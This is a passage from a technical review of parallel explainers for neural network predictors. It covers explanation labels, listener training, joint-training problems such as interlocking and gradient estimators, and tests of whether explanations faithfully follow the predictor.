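In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) tested how many of the training examples need a code by deleting the codes from a random share of them. They trained one model to predict the missing codes from the input and the label, filled the gaps with its predictions, and trained TED on the completed data. Accuracy on both labels and reasons fell only slightly with codes for 10% of the examples, and moderately with codes for 1%. This held for three of the four algorithms they tried, and the fourth was unstable throughout. On the loan data, 1% is about 80 applications for nine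 possible reasons.

Eighty examples are unlikely to be enough to learn the reasons people give. The codes again came from short rules about the classifier's input features, and Hind and colleagues suggest that this is why so few examples sufficed. They tried to imitate human disagreement by randomly varying the thresholds, since one loan officer's "high debt" is another's "medium debt", and the best algorithms stayed close to the highest accuracy possible under that noise. But people also disagree about which considerations matter at all. Some labels also have no reason to record. A loan officer can note a reason when refusing an application, but a default is not a decision, and anybody would find it hard to explain one from the application form.

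*Teaching Meaningful Explanations* uses labels from people, but they are ratings rather than reasons. In its largest experiment, the predictor rates the aesthetic quality of photographs, and a parallel explainer that shares its early layers estimates 11 attributes, each labeled with the average of five people's ratings. At the best weight for the explanation loss, the share of photographs that the predictor placed in the correct third for quality rose from 41.4% to 47.3%, and the attribute estimates were more accurate than those from a network trained on attributes alone. At two and a half times that weight, the share fell to 31.9%, about chance level. In another experiment, with 338 molecules and people's descriptions of their smell, the joint model classified the pleasantness of 31 of 69 test molecules correctly, against 34 for a comparable model without explanations. Human labels can therefore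 improve the shared features, but they don't do so reliably.

### Rules in place of annotators

An expert can sometimes write a pattern faster than anyone could annotate the examples it covers. *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) uses patterns for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two names in a sentence are related. One pattern consists of a person's name, the words "was born in" and a city. When a pattern matches a training sentence and gives the right relation, the pattern's words become the explanation label. In TACRED, the paper's main dataset, the patterns match only 20.7% of the training sentences that contain a relation.

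The explainer marks words as important, and the relation classifier works from those words and the two names. Training begins with the matched sentences and then adds all the others, for which the system has to find its own labels. Words the explainer scores above 0.8 count as important, and words below 0.2 as unimportant. Suppose it scores "was" at 0.19, "born" at 0.86 and "in" at 0.25. "In" falls between the two thresholds, so the system tries both "born" and "born in". If the classifier gives the correct relation a probability of 0.8 from "born" and 0.5 from "born in", "born" becomes the label for that sentence and the explainer trains on it.

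Tang and Surdeanu varied the number of patterns. They also fitted a selector like Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's to the same language model and trained it without any patterns. The table includes this selector too.

| Patterns per relation (average) | F1 for relations | F1 for marked words, against the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| none (selector) | 69.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.98 | 69.2 | 75.0 |
| 3.56 | 70.9 | 91.3 |
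| 5.02 | 70.5 | 91.2 |
| 7.27 | 71.1 | 95.8 |

The same language model without an explainer scores 70.1 for relations, so the patterns make almost no difference to the answers. They do greatly improve the explanations, and a single pattern per relation accounts for most of that improvement. On CoNLL04, a smaller dataset in which one sentence often contains several relations, the explainer also improved the answers, raising F1 from 75.8 to 79.5. The selector without patterns reached 79.1, so most of the gain came from narrowing the text rather than from the labels.

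Tang and Surdeanu recognise that the last column favours the explainers that trained on patterns, so they took 100 test sentences that no pattern matched and marked the important words themselves, working separately and without seeing any system's output. Their explainer scored 62.1 against these marks, and the selector scored 8.3. The best post hoc method, which hides one word at a time and measures the effect, scored 36.5.

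The selector scores low because it marks too many words. It found 70% of the words that people marked, but only 5% of the words it chose were among them, so it marked roughly fifteen times as many words as people did. A stronger penalty on length might have helped, so the 54-point gap probably overstates what the patterns contribute.

Tang and Surdeanu regard their explanations as faithful by design, because the classifier relies only on the marked words, so they did not test faithfulness. This claim is too strong, because the classifier receives those words as vectors from a language model that has already processed the whole sentence. The vector for "born" can contain information about words that the explainer left unmarked. To guarantee that the unmarked words had no influence, the system would have to remove them before the language model runs.

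### A few written explanations

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, start with between 70 and 203 human explanations per dataset and treat the explanation of every other example as a latent variable, a quantity that exists but that nobody has observed. A generator, q(e | x, y), writes an explanation from the sentence and its label, and a predictor, p(y | x, e), computes the label from the sentence and an explanation. Training raises a lower bound on the probability of the correct label:

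log p(y | x) ≥ E[ log p(y | x, e) + log p(e | x) − log q(e | x, y) ]

where E is the average over explanations that the generator writes. The first term is high when the explanations help the predictor reach the right label. The other two penalise explanations that would be unlikely for the sentence if the label were unknown.

Zhou and colleagues first train both networks on the human explanations, then alternate between two steps. In the first, they train the generator to reproduce the human explanation where there is one, and elsewhere to produce explanations that lead the current predictor to the right label. In the second, they hold the generator fixed and train the predictor on the generated explanations.

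They ran this with all the class labels and again with only a small share of them. In the second case, the system also labels new sentences when it is confident, writes explanations for them, and adds the labeled sentences and explanations to its training data. The self-training baseline also adds sentences it labels confidently, but without explanations. TACRED and SemEval are relation datasets, and the other two datasets contain opinions about restaurants and laptops.

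| Dataset | Human explanations | Labels, full set | F1, plain classifier | F1, with explanations | Labels, small set | F1, self-training | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 139 | 68,006 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 2,751 | 36.9 | 42.5 |
| SemEval | 203 | 7,016 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 1,210 | 59.5 | 66.4 |
| Restaurant | 75 | 2,830 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 107 | 47.2 | 59.5 |
| Laptop | 70 | 1,806 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 135 | 42.3 | 63.6 |

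With plenty of class labels, the explanations add one to three points, although a larger plain classifier does slightly better on TACRED, at 66.4. With few labels, the explanations add 6 to 21 points. Their content also matters. Replacing 80% of their words at random lowered the opinion results to about two points below those of the plain classifier.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of human explanations. With as few as 15, alternating training beat a version that trains only the predictor. The predictor-only version stopped improving at about 45 explanations, while the alternating version kept improving.

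These explanations are unusually informative. A typical one is that the phrase "'s mother" stands between the two names, with no more than three words separating them. A rule like this, stated in English, can apply to hundreds of sentences, whereas an e-SNLI explanation, such as one about holding a stick, applies to a single pair. The finding that 15 explanations are useful therefore probably wouldn't carry over to explanations like those in e-SNLI.

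The connection between explanation and answer is weaker at test time. The generator needs a label, and a new sentence has none, so the predictor works from ten explanations taken from the most similar training sentences. After the predictor chooses a label, the generator writes an explanation for the new sentence. The user sees this explanation, but the predictor never received it. Zhou and colleagues concede that the generator can write whatever fits the predicted label, though they think its role in training the predictor reduces the problem. Five graduate students rated the generator's explanations at 3.51 out of 5 for consistency with the prediction, compared with 3.14 for the same language model fine-tuned only on the human explanations. Some explanations are poor. For a sentence about a journalist who takes her family to Tuskegee, the label is that "journalist" is the woman's title,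 and the generated reason is that the word "family" comes right after "her".

Liu, Chen and Dai (2023), in *Parallel Sentence-Level Explanation Generation for Real-World Low-Resource Scenarios*, reduce the supervision to 30 human explanations and then to none. "Parallel" in their title means that the network produces all the words of an explanation at once. This takes 47 milliseconds on the sentence-pair task, against about a second for Camburu and colleagues' word-by-word system. The network is also parallel in the usual sense, because it predicts the label from the same hidden layer without using the finished explanation.

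They used a different kind of label for each level of supervision:

- With all the e-SNLI explanations, the network got 85.2% of labels right, compared with 82.4% when it trained without explanations.
- The 30 explanations belong to another task, deciding whether two people in a sentence are married. Liu and colleagues turned them into labelling rules and sentence templates, and applied these to some 22,000 unlabelled sentences. Accuracy was 87.1% with the resulting explanations and 85.0% without.
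- For the sentence pairs with no human explanations, they paraphrased the input by machine translation and used the paraphrase as the target. Accuracy was 83.1%.

The sentence-pair system therefore lost two points of accuracy when it was trained with no human explanations instead of half a million. The effect on the quality of its explanations is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues used another trained classifier to decide whether an explanation was reasonable for the input and the predicted label. It accepted 85.1% of the explanations from the fully supervised network and 72.7% from the one with no human explanations. But the second network had been trained to restate its input, and paraphrasing "a woman walks her dog" as "A lady is out with her dog" gives no reason why one sentence contradicts another. A score of 72.7% after training on such targets is a reason to doubt the classifier,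 and a study with human readers would be more convincing.

### Training with a listener

An explainer can be trained without explanation labels if its loss is low when a second model, the listener, recovers the predictor's answer from the explanation. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) use this method with a text classifier that they have already trained. The explainer receives the text, the classifier's hidden layers and sometimes its answer, and picks out a few words as a message. The listener, which they call the layperson, predicts the classifier's answer from this message. Treviso and Martins measure the share of texts on which the two answers match, a form of fidelity that they call the communication success rate.

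Without outside supervision, the explainer and listener can learn a code. Almost every film review contains both "the" and "of", so the explainer could send "the" for a positive review and "of" for a negative one. The listener would be right nearly every time, but a person reading the messages would learn nothing about the reviews. Similarly, a selector and its predictor can learn a code in which particular pixels stand for particular digits.

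Treviso and Martins take four precautions. They forbid the explainer to send stopwords, the common function words that appear in almost every text. They hide the classifier's answer from it most of the time, so that by the end of training it sees the answer in only 20% of cases. The listener is a simple linear model that adds up a weight for each word, because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. And the loss has a second term:

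L = −log p(ŷ | m) + λ · ‖h̃ − h‖²

Here h is the classifier's internal representation of the text and h̃ is the explainer's estimate of it. This term is meant to make the explainer take into account how the classifier processes the text.

The ban on stopwords removes the easiest code, since few other words occur in every review. But where a review contains both "film" and "movie", the explainer could still send "film" for positive and "movie" for negative. Hiding the answer doesn't prevent this, because the explainer can predict the answer from the whole text. The term with h̃ requires the explainer to represent the classifier's hidden layers somewhere, but not to choose words that reflect them. These measures make a code harder to learn but don't rule it out, so whether people can use the messages is stronger evidence. Treviso and Martins report strong results with human readers on text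 classification.

For sentence pairs, the success rate may overstate how much the message helps the listener. The message contains only words from the first sentence, but the listener also receives the whole second sentence. The second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label, so a listener could often agree with the classifier while ignoring the message.

Kanehira and Harada (2018), in *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, apply the idea to images and restrict the form of the explanations much more tightly. Each explanation consists of one attribute, such as "because the colour is red", and a small set of example images. One network chooses the attribute and another chooses the examples. The listener, here called the reasoner, has to recover a frozen predictor's answer from the attribute, the examples and the original image. It can only vote among the classes of the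 chosen examples, and it ignores every example that lacks the stated attribute.

The main part of the training objective is

log [ q(y | x, s, D) / average of q(y | x, s′, D) over the attributes s′ that the explainer might have chosen ]

where q is the reasoner's probability for the predictor's answer, s is the attribute and D is the set of examples. Suppose two attributes are equally likely. If the reasoner gives the answer a probability of 0.9 with "red head" and 0.3 with "grey back", the average is 0.6 and "red head" earns log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If the examples lead to 0.9 with either attribute, the reward is zero. The pair therefore has to work together, which is what Kanehira and Harada mean by "complemental".

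During training, the explainer may name only attributes that the image has. This prevents it from using "red" as an arbitrary symbol for a class, but it means that every training image needs attribute labels, though not written reasons. These labels are not available at test time, so the explainer chooses only the kind of attribute, such as colour. The system then fills in the value for which the reasoner gives the predicted class the highest probability, without directly checking that the image has that colour.

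The network that selects the examples can also pass on the answer through them, because it receives the predicted class. For a photograph labelled "woodpecker" with the attribute "green background", it could select woodpeckers in front of leaves and treecreepers in front of bark. The reasoner would keep only the examples with green backgrounds, which are all woodpeckers, and answer correctly. Every part of this explanation is readable and true of the pictures, but it would give a person the false impression that green backgrounds distinguish woodpeckers from treecreepers.

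### Which parallel explainers need explanation labels

An in-series explainer can learn from class labels because a bad explanation leads to a bad answer. A parallel explainer needs an extra training signal because the predictor does not use its output, but people don't have to supply that signal. FLINT and the method of Bassan and colleagues both train parallel explainers without explanation labels. FLINT's explainer learns its attributes by matching the predictor's answers and rebuilding the image. Bassan and colleagues derive their masks by testing whether the answer changes when the rest of the input does.

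The claim is right for explanations written as sentences, because matching an answer can't teach a network to write English. The network has to learn from text, either half a million annotated pairs or a language model's pre-training plus a hundred examples. But in-series explainers that write sentences need this text too, and a shortage can hurt them more. In Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiment, having too few explanations reduced the accuracy of the system that explained first but not of the one that predicted first. The need for labels therefore depends more on the kind of explanation than on how the explainer is connected to the predictor.

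Explanations chosen from a fixed list of reasons need labels by definition, though perhaps only a few if the reasons follow simple rules. Explanations made of marked words, pixels or learned concepts need labels only if they should resemble what people would choose. In Tang and Surdeanu's results, labels raised agreement with human marks from 8 to 62, while relation scores barely changed.

That agreement is plausibility, and whether it justifies the cost of labelling depends on what else the labels change. In Tang and Surdeanu's system, the marked words are passed to the classifier, so better marks also change the evidence it uses. A parallel explainer can influence the predictor only through the layers they share. If those layers can represent both trunks and red heads, teaching the explainer to mark red heads will make its explanations more convincing while the predictor continues to use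 the trunk.

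## Training the two networks together

Whatever the training signal is, training both networks in one run means that several losses act on the same weights. Simply adding the losses up and training on the sum often fails, because some of them have an easy solution that explains nothing, and that solution can be the closest one early in training.

### Adding the losses in stages

In FLINT, for example, which learns its own visual attributes, the predictor and explainer both start by returning more or less random class probabilities. The output-fidelity loss rewards matching outputs, which the two networks can produce by giving every image the same class. The conciseness terms favor few and weak attributes, so they start to suppress attributes before any responds to a wheel or a sleeve. The classification and reconstruction losses counteract both shortcuts, but they depend on features the networks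 still have to learn.

FLINT's developers found that introducing all the losses at once often led to "very poor optimization". *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* gives the schedule they used instead, in epochs (passes through the training data).

| Epoch | Classification | Reconstruction (γ) | Output fidelity (β) | Conciseness and diversity (δ, η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on | on | off | off |
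| 3 | on | on | on | off |
| 4 onwards | on | on | on | on |

After two epochs the predictor is reasonably accurate, so the explainer can learn to match sensible answers in the third. By the fourth, the attributes should be informative enough to be worth choosing between. Barratt took this idea further by training his explainer only after the classifier had stopped improving.

This still leaves four weights to tune (β, γ, δ and η), as well as the number of attributes and the hidden layers to read them from. Trying every combination of three values for each weight would take 81 training runs.

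Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among the runs, as Ellinson and colleagues found with the selector INVASE. On their artificial data, it predicted best when the weight λ was 0.45 or 0.95 but identified the important features better at 0.1. When they added 89 irrelevant features, ordinary tuning led them to λ = 1.2. On one dataset, INVASE then scored an F1 of 0 for finding the important features, compared with 100 at λ = 0.6. They could tell that 0.6 was better only because they had made the data and knew which features were important. The right λ may also depend on the size of the training set, since they had to lower it for REAL-X when they went from 10,000 examples to a million.

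Adding losses also hides differences between solutions. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) compare two systems. One has a prediction loss of 0 and an explanation penalty of 1, and the other has 0.5 for both. With equal weights the totals are the same, but the first predicts perfectly and explains badly.

### Gradients through discrete choices

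A loss can train an explainer only if a small change in the explainer's weights changes the loss. Suppose a selector keeps a pixel when its score is above 0.5. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the pixel hidden, so the predictor receives the same image, the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The same problem arises when a generator writes words, because raising the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31 usually doesn't change which word it draws.

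If the explainer makes its choices at random, however, the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities of those choices. Several methods estimate the gradient of that average. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true gradient, and its variance is how much it changes from one draw to the next.

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, multiplies the loss of a draw by the gradient of that draw's log-probability:

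∇ E[L(m)] = E[L(m) · ∇ log p(m)]

Here m is the choice and p(m) is its probability. The loss can come from any process, because no gradient has to pass through it. Hendricks and colleagues used this method to train their bird explainer on the reward for a finished sentence, and INVASE uses it to learn which features to keep.

The estimator is unbiased but noisy. Suppose a selector keeps a feature with probability 0.5, and the loss is 2 if it keeps the feature and 3 if it drops it. The true gradient with respect to the probability is 2 − 3 = −1. A single draw gives an estimate of +4 if the selector keeps the feature and −6 if it drops it. These average to −1, but half the draws have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 2.5 from the loss makes both estimates exactly −1. INVASE gets a baseline of this kind from a network it trains on the full input. A baseline can't remove all the noise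 when the selector makes hundreds of choices and receives only one loss for all of them. The same problem arises when the explanation is a sentence, because "red eye" and "a" receive the same reward.

L2X uses the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces the hard choice with a soft one:

m_i = exp((s_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j + g_j)/τ)

s_i is the log-probability of choosing feature i, g_i is random noise and τ is a temperature that the builder sets. If the noisy scores of two features differ by 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. A gradient can pass through these weights. At the higher temperature, though, the predictor trains on inputs in which both features are partly visible, so the gradient belongs to a different loss from the one with hard choices. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias and raises the variance. The weights then barely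 respond to a change in the scores unless two scores are nearly tied, when they respond sharply.

REBAR, which REAL-X uses, combines the two approaches. It starts from the score-function estimate and uses a relaxed version of the same draw to predict much of the noise, which it subtracts. It then adds back the average of what it subtracted, so the estimate stays unbiased. Each step has to run the predictor on relaxed choices as well as on the real one.

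| Estimator | Used in | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | Hendricks and colleagues' explainer, INVASE | none | high, lower with a baseline |
| Gumbel-Softmax | L2X | yes, less at low temperatures | low, higher at low temperatures |
| REBAR | REAL-X | none | lower than the plain score function |

L2X was the fastest of the three selectors in Ellinson and colleagues' test. INVASE took 79 minutes and REAL-X took 76 seconds. They attribute INVASE's longer running time to the score-function estimator, but the settings account for much of the difference. INVASE ran for 10,000 epochs with about 100,000 weights, while REAL-X ran for 500 epochs with 57,000. INVASE took 62 times as long as REAL-X overall, but only about three times as long per epoch. INVASE may need more epochs because its gradients are noisy, but they didn't test whether it would have done as well with fewer.

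Their own method, Hide&Seek, does not need these estimators because it blends features instead of choosing between them. It also has only about 3,000 weights.

### When each network holds the other back

A selector with a usable gradient can still go the wrong way, because the gradient depends on what the predictor has learned so far. Suppose a review has two sentences, of which the first is more informative, but the selector happens to start with the second. The predictor then learns only from the second sentence. If the selector tries the first, the predictor does badly, so the selector goes back to the second and the predictor adapts to it even more. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking and illustrate it with these losses:

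| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best loss is 1. But if both networks have settled on sentence 2, changing only the selector raises the loss from 2 to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Moving the selector gradually toward sentence 1 doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1, and suppose the predictor always uses the better of its two settings. The loss is then the smaller of π + 20(1 − π) and 10π + 2(1 − π). It rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1 at π = 1.

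Yu and colleagues prove that when each selector is paired with its best predictor, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities π, meaning it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. This is because the average loss for any fixed predictor is linear in π, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

Concavity allows a trap but doesn't guarantee one, because a straight line is also concave. A predictor able to learn both sentences separately would produce a line that slopes down all the way to the better sentence. But it could learn from that sentence only if the selector picked it often enough.

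To test this, Yu and colleagues deliberately caused the problem in models that predict a beer's aroma or palate (how it feels in the mouth) rating from a review. Before joint training, they trained the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about the beer's appearance. The table compares Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's original design with A2R, Yu and colleagues' remedy. F1 measures agreement with the words that people marked.

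| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | Original: F1 | Original: first sentence picked | A2R: F1 | A2R: first sentence picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

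After 20 epochs on first sentences, the original palate selector always picked the first sentence, which contains the right evidence in only 0.2% of the test reviews. The ratings were still right 75.6% of the time, compared with 83.8% after ordinary training. Someone who checked only accuracy would see a somewhat weaker system and might not notice that almost all the explanations were wrong.

A2R adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the selector's score for it. Because this input includes every sentence, the selector can learn that a sentence it rarely picks is useful. The selector trains on the second predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. The second predictor is used only during training, so the final answer still depends only on the selected text.

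Without the deliberate trap, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, and left it practically unchanged for appearance. Yu and colleagues think interlocking explains this pattern. In the early epochs of ordinary training for aroma or palate, the original selector picked sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews, but they saw nothing comparable for appearance. This is some evidence for their explanation, but A2R also differs in other ways, so some of the gain may come from adding a second predictor that receives the full review.

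### Remedies

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, object that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and adds another weight to tune. The tuning seems manageable, since A2R worked reasonably well with weights between 0.1 and 2. The lack of a guarantee is a fair point, as the last row of the table shows, though Yu and colleagues suspect that something other than interlocking caused that result. Removing the penalty for disagreement should prevent interlocking altogether, but F1 was still only 2.2 when they did so. They think the predictor may have become so fixed that its gradient almost vanished.

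Li and colleagues instead train a selector and predictor together, discard the selector, and train a new one against the frozen predictor. They then freeze the new selector and fine-tune the predictor. Ruggeri and Signorelli point out that interlocking can still occur during the initial joint training and leave the new selector to learn from a bad predictor.

A less demanding remedy is to change the learning rates, which set the size of each training step. In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the selector and predictor different rates. If the predictor learns more slowly, the selector can try other sentences before the predictor becomes too specialised. Finding the right ratio takes some trial and error. The two networks can also share an encoder, the layers that turn words into features. Because the selector reads the whole text,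 the shared layers learn from all of it. According to a review in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), the shared encoder gave the largest improvement among several remedies for a related failure, in which the two networks settle on trivial patterns in the text.

Ruggeri and Signorelli avoid training the two networks side by side. Their system, GenSPP, starts with a population of random selectors. It freezes each one and trains a new predictor for it from scratch, so no selector benefits from a predictor that has already adapted to it. It then scores each pair on both prediction and explanation, combines and randomly alters the better selectors to make new ones, and repeats the process.

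GenSPP needs the large random jumps as well as fresh predictors. Yu and colleagues' concave curve already assumes the best predictor for every selector, so fresh predictors would not remove the hump in the middle of the curve, but large jumps can cross it. The drawback is the amount of training, since a search with 50 selectors and 100 rounds that each replace half of them would train 2,550 predictors. Ruggeri and Signorelli report better highlights than competing methods at similar accuracy, on one artificial dataset and one of hate speech. That is limited evidence for a method whose training demands would matter most with large networks.

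The random masks that protect REAL-X against encoding probably help here too, because its predictor learns to use every feature, whatever the selector prefers.

A low sparsity penalty early in training has a similar effect, because the selector has little reason to hide anything while the predictor is still learning. Ellinson and colleagues increase the penalty gradually in Hide&Seek. In epoch t of T it is

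λ_t = (t/T)² · λ_max

With 500 epochs and λ_max = 0.3, the penalty is 0.003 at epoch 50, 0.075 at epoch 250 and 0.3 at the end. The experiments also included other powers in place of the square. The figures below are averages over six artificial datasets and 20 runs. AUROC measures prediction, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Power of t/T | Important features found | Share of selections that were irrelevant | F1 | AUROC |
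|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 5.3% | 44.5 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 78.4% | 2.7% | 82.9 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.5% | 97.3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.3% | 96.7 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 6.7% | 95.4 | 0.83 |

Squaring raises F1 by 14 points over a straight-line increase, a large effect for a one-line change. All the schedules end with the same penalty, so the differences come from how the penalty rises. But the slower schedules also apply less penalty in total. The average over training is 0.2 with a power of 0.5, 0.15 with a straight line and 0.1 with the square, so a straight-line increase to a lower maximum might close some of the gap. Ellinson and colleagues compared the total loss at several maximum values on one dataset, and the square did best once the penalty was strong enough to matter. Their comparison of F1 scores doesn't include a constant penalty, which would be the natural baseline.

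Gradual schedules don't always help. Yu and colleagues tried increasing A2R's penalty for disagreement from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and the results were slightly worse in nearly every setting.

### Joint training or a frozen predictor

A builder can avoid many of these problems by freezing the predictor, so the main question is what joint training offers in return. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, compared the two directly. Their parallel explainer points to training examples. It computes its own class prediction from the similarity between a new input and stored examples:

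h(x) = softmax(Σ_n α_n · f(x_n)ᵀ f(x))

f gives the features from the layers shared with the predictor, and α_n contains the influence of example n on each class. For a new bird photograph, the explanation might be that it resembles two particular woodpeckers from the training set. People can't make much use of hundreds of examples, so a penalty with weight η pushes most of the influences to zero. The full loss also contains the predictor's classification error and a term with weight λ for the mismatch between the two predictions.

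Iwata and Yoshikawa used three small tables of measurements and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and averaged results over ten splits of each dataset. Their frozen baseline had the same explainer and penalty. When the explanation could contain only a few examples, joint training gave clearly higher fidelity (which they call faithfulness) at about the same accuracy. They also tried using the explainer as the classifier. This makes fidelity perfect by definition, but accuracy was lower because a few examples are not enough to classify well.

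They chose η by the geometric mean of accuracy and fidelity on held-out data, which is more sensible than using accuracy alone. Raising λ generally increased fidelity and reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they attribute the high fidelity at large values of λ to unstable training. They don't explain the connection, but two networks that fail in the same way, for instance by giving every image the same class, would agree perfectly, so a high fidelity score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

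Joint training took 18 to 69% longer than fitting the explainer to the frozen predictor. On the largest table, with 2,310 examples, it took 19,184 seconds, compared with 11,330. These times exclude training the frozen predictor, so joint training may not be slower overall. Freezing saves time during tuning, since the builder can try a new η or λ without training the predictor again.

In *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) argue for freezing the predictor. Their predictor, StrGNN, flags suspicious links in a network that changes over time, such as an unusual transfer between two accounts. Their explainer uses masks that multiply signals inside the predictor to mark which nearby interactions and which moment in the recent past led to the alarm. When every mask value is 1, the predictor's calculation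 is unchanged, and in their test the detection scores with and without the explainer matched to within rounding error.

Nekka and colleagues argue that organisations often have a detector they can't retrain, and that self-explaining detectors typically lose some accuracy. They also argue that joint training mixes competing objectives, whereas separate networks can improve independently. They did not train a joint version for comparison.

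Their most concrete evidence of competing objectives comes from inside the explainer. Its two parts, one for interactions and one for time, at first shared a table of learned values, and improving either part made the other worse. Giving each part its own table solved the problem, which suggests that the conflict came from sharing weights rather than from training at the same time. A jointly trained predictor and explainer could also use separate layers, but the explanation loss would then influence the predictor less, and that influence is the main reason for joint training.

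Freezing doesn't make the explainer stable, either. Nekka and colleagues' explainer averaged 0.286 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.078, on a score from 0 to 1 that combines the effects of keeping and removing the marked evidence. Random marks scored 0.201. A simple gradient method that needs no training scored 0.340 on the same detector and hardly varied.

Iwata and Yoshikawa give a reason not to freeze the predictor. A small explainer can't approximate some trained predictors well, and only changing the predictor can fix that. For example, Nekka and colleagues' masks can show which interactions the detector relied on, but they can't reduce that number.

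Joint training seems to help more when the explainer is more restricted. FLINT's explainer could use dozens of attributes taken from the hidden layers, and joint training clearly improved its fidelity on only one of four datasets. Iwata and Yoshikawa's explainer could use only a handful of examples, and joint training improved its fidelity much more. These gains in fidelity don't establish that the explanations are faithful.

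## Tests of whether the explanation follows the predictor

The main objection to parallel explainers is that removing one from a trained system leaves every prediction unchanged. High fidelity doesn't answer this objection. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) classes explanations produced alongside the answer as rationalisations, open to the same doubts as post hoc ones, because they take no part in constructing the answer. A more convincing explanation makes the problem worse. If a network detects cancer from an irrelevant artefact in the scan while the explanation highlights plausible tissue, a doctor may trust the result for the wrong reason.

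Suppose an explainer receives only the predicted label and writes the same sentence for every cardinal: "This is a cardinal because it is a red bird with a crest and a black face." The sentence fits most photographs of male cardinals, and a birdwatcher would accept it. But it would be the same whether the classifier relied on the crest, the bird feeder or the snow. Hendricks and colleagues built a very similar generator, which received the species but not the photograph, and birdwatchers ranked its sentences second among those of five systems.

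Joint training on shared layers doesn't show that the explanation follows the predictor either. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) discusses two networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not and also score visual attributes such as roundness and spikiness. Their developers present the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis because the branches that produce the two outputs meet near the base of the network. Elton objects that the developers give no evidence that the scores are related to the diagnosis.

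A parallel explainer could be accurate without helping to produce the answer if it detected and reported the features that decided the answer. Similarly, a speedometer does nothing to move a car but is accurate because the wheels drive it. The usual losses reward resemblance to human explanations or agreement with the answer. They don't require the explainer to report the deciding features, so researchers have to test whether it does.

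### Why agreement is not enough

The cardinal explainer has a fidelity of 100%, because its sentence always implies the predicted species. FLINT's explainer has much more information, since it uses the predictor's hidden layers. But its developers acknowledge that the two networks differ in their last layers. The explainer's last layers could therefore rely on a red head while the predictor's rely on a tree trunk, and the networks would still agree whenever both features appeared together.

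In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) showed that an explanation can match a predictor's answers even when it uses features that contain very little information. They trained ordinary classifiers on images of digits and on film reviews, and had LIME explain the answers using a second, simpler set of features, such as the pixels of a shrunken image. They then added random noise to the simpler features only. The classifiers' answers didn't change, because their inputs were still clean, and LIME's formulas matched those answers almost perfectly however noisy the simpler features became. This is possible because LIME fits a new formula for every input, which gives it enough freedom to match each answer.

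Equally accurate networks can work in different ways. Elton cites a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, in which the visual explanations changed between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Contradictory explanations

A system that gives contradictory reasons must be flawed. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions in the in-series system with attention, the best of the earlier sentence-pair systems.

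Simple rules turned the system's explanation for each test pair into statements that contradict it. One rule deletes "not". Another moves the explanation's content into a template for a different label, so "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to work backwards from an explanation, then took the first sentence of the pair and the contradictory statement and produced a new second sentence that might lead the system to generate that statement. The original system was then run on the new pair, and its explanation was checked for a word-for-word match with the contradictory statement.

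Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the system labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It labelled "The guy is outside" as a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

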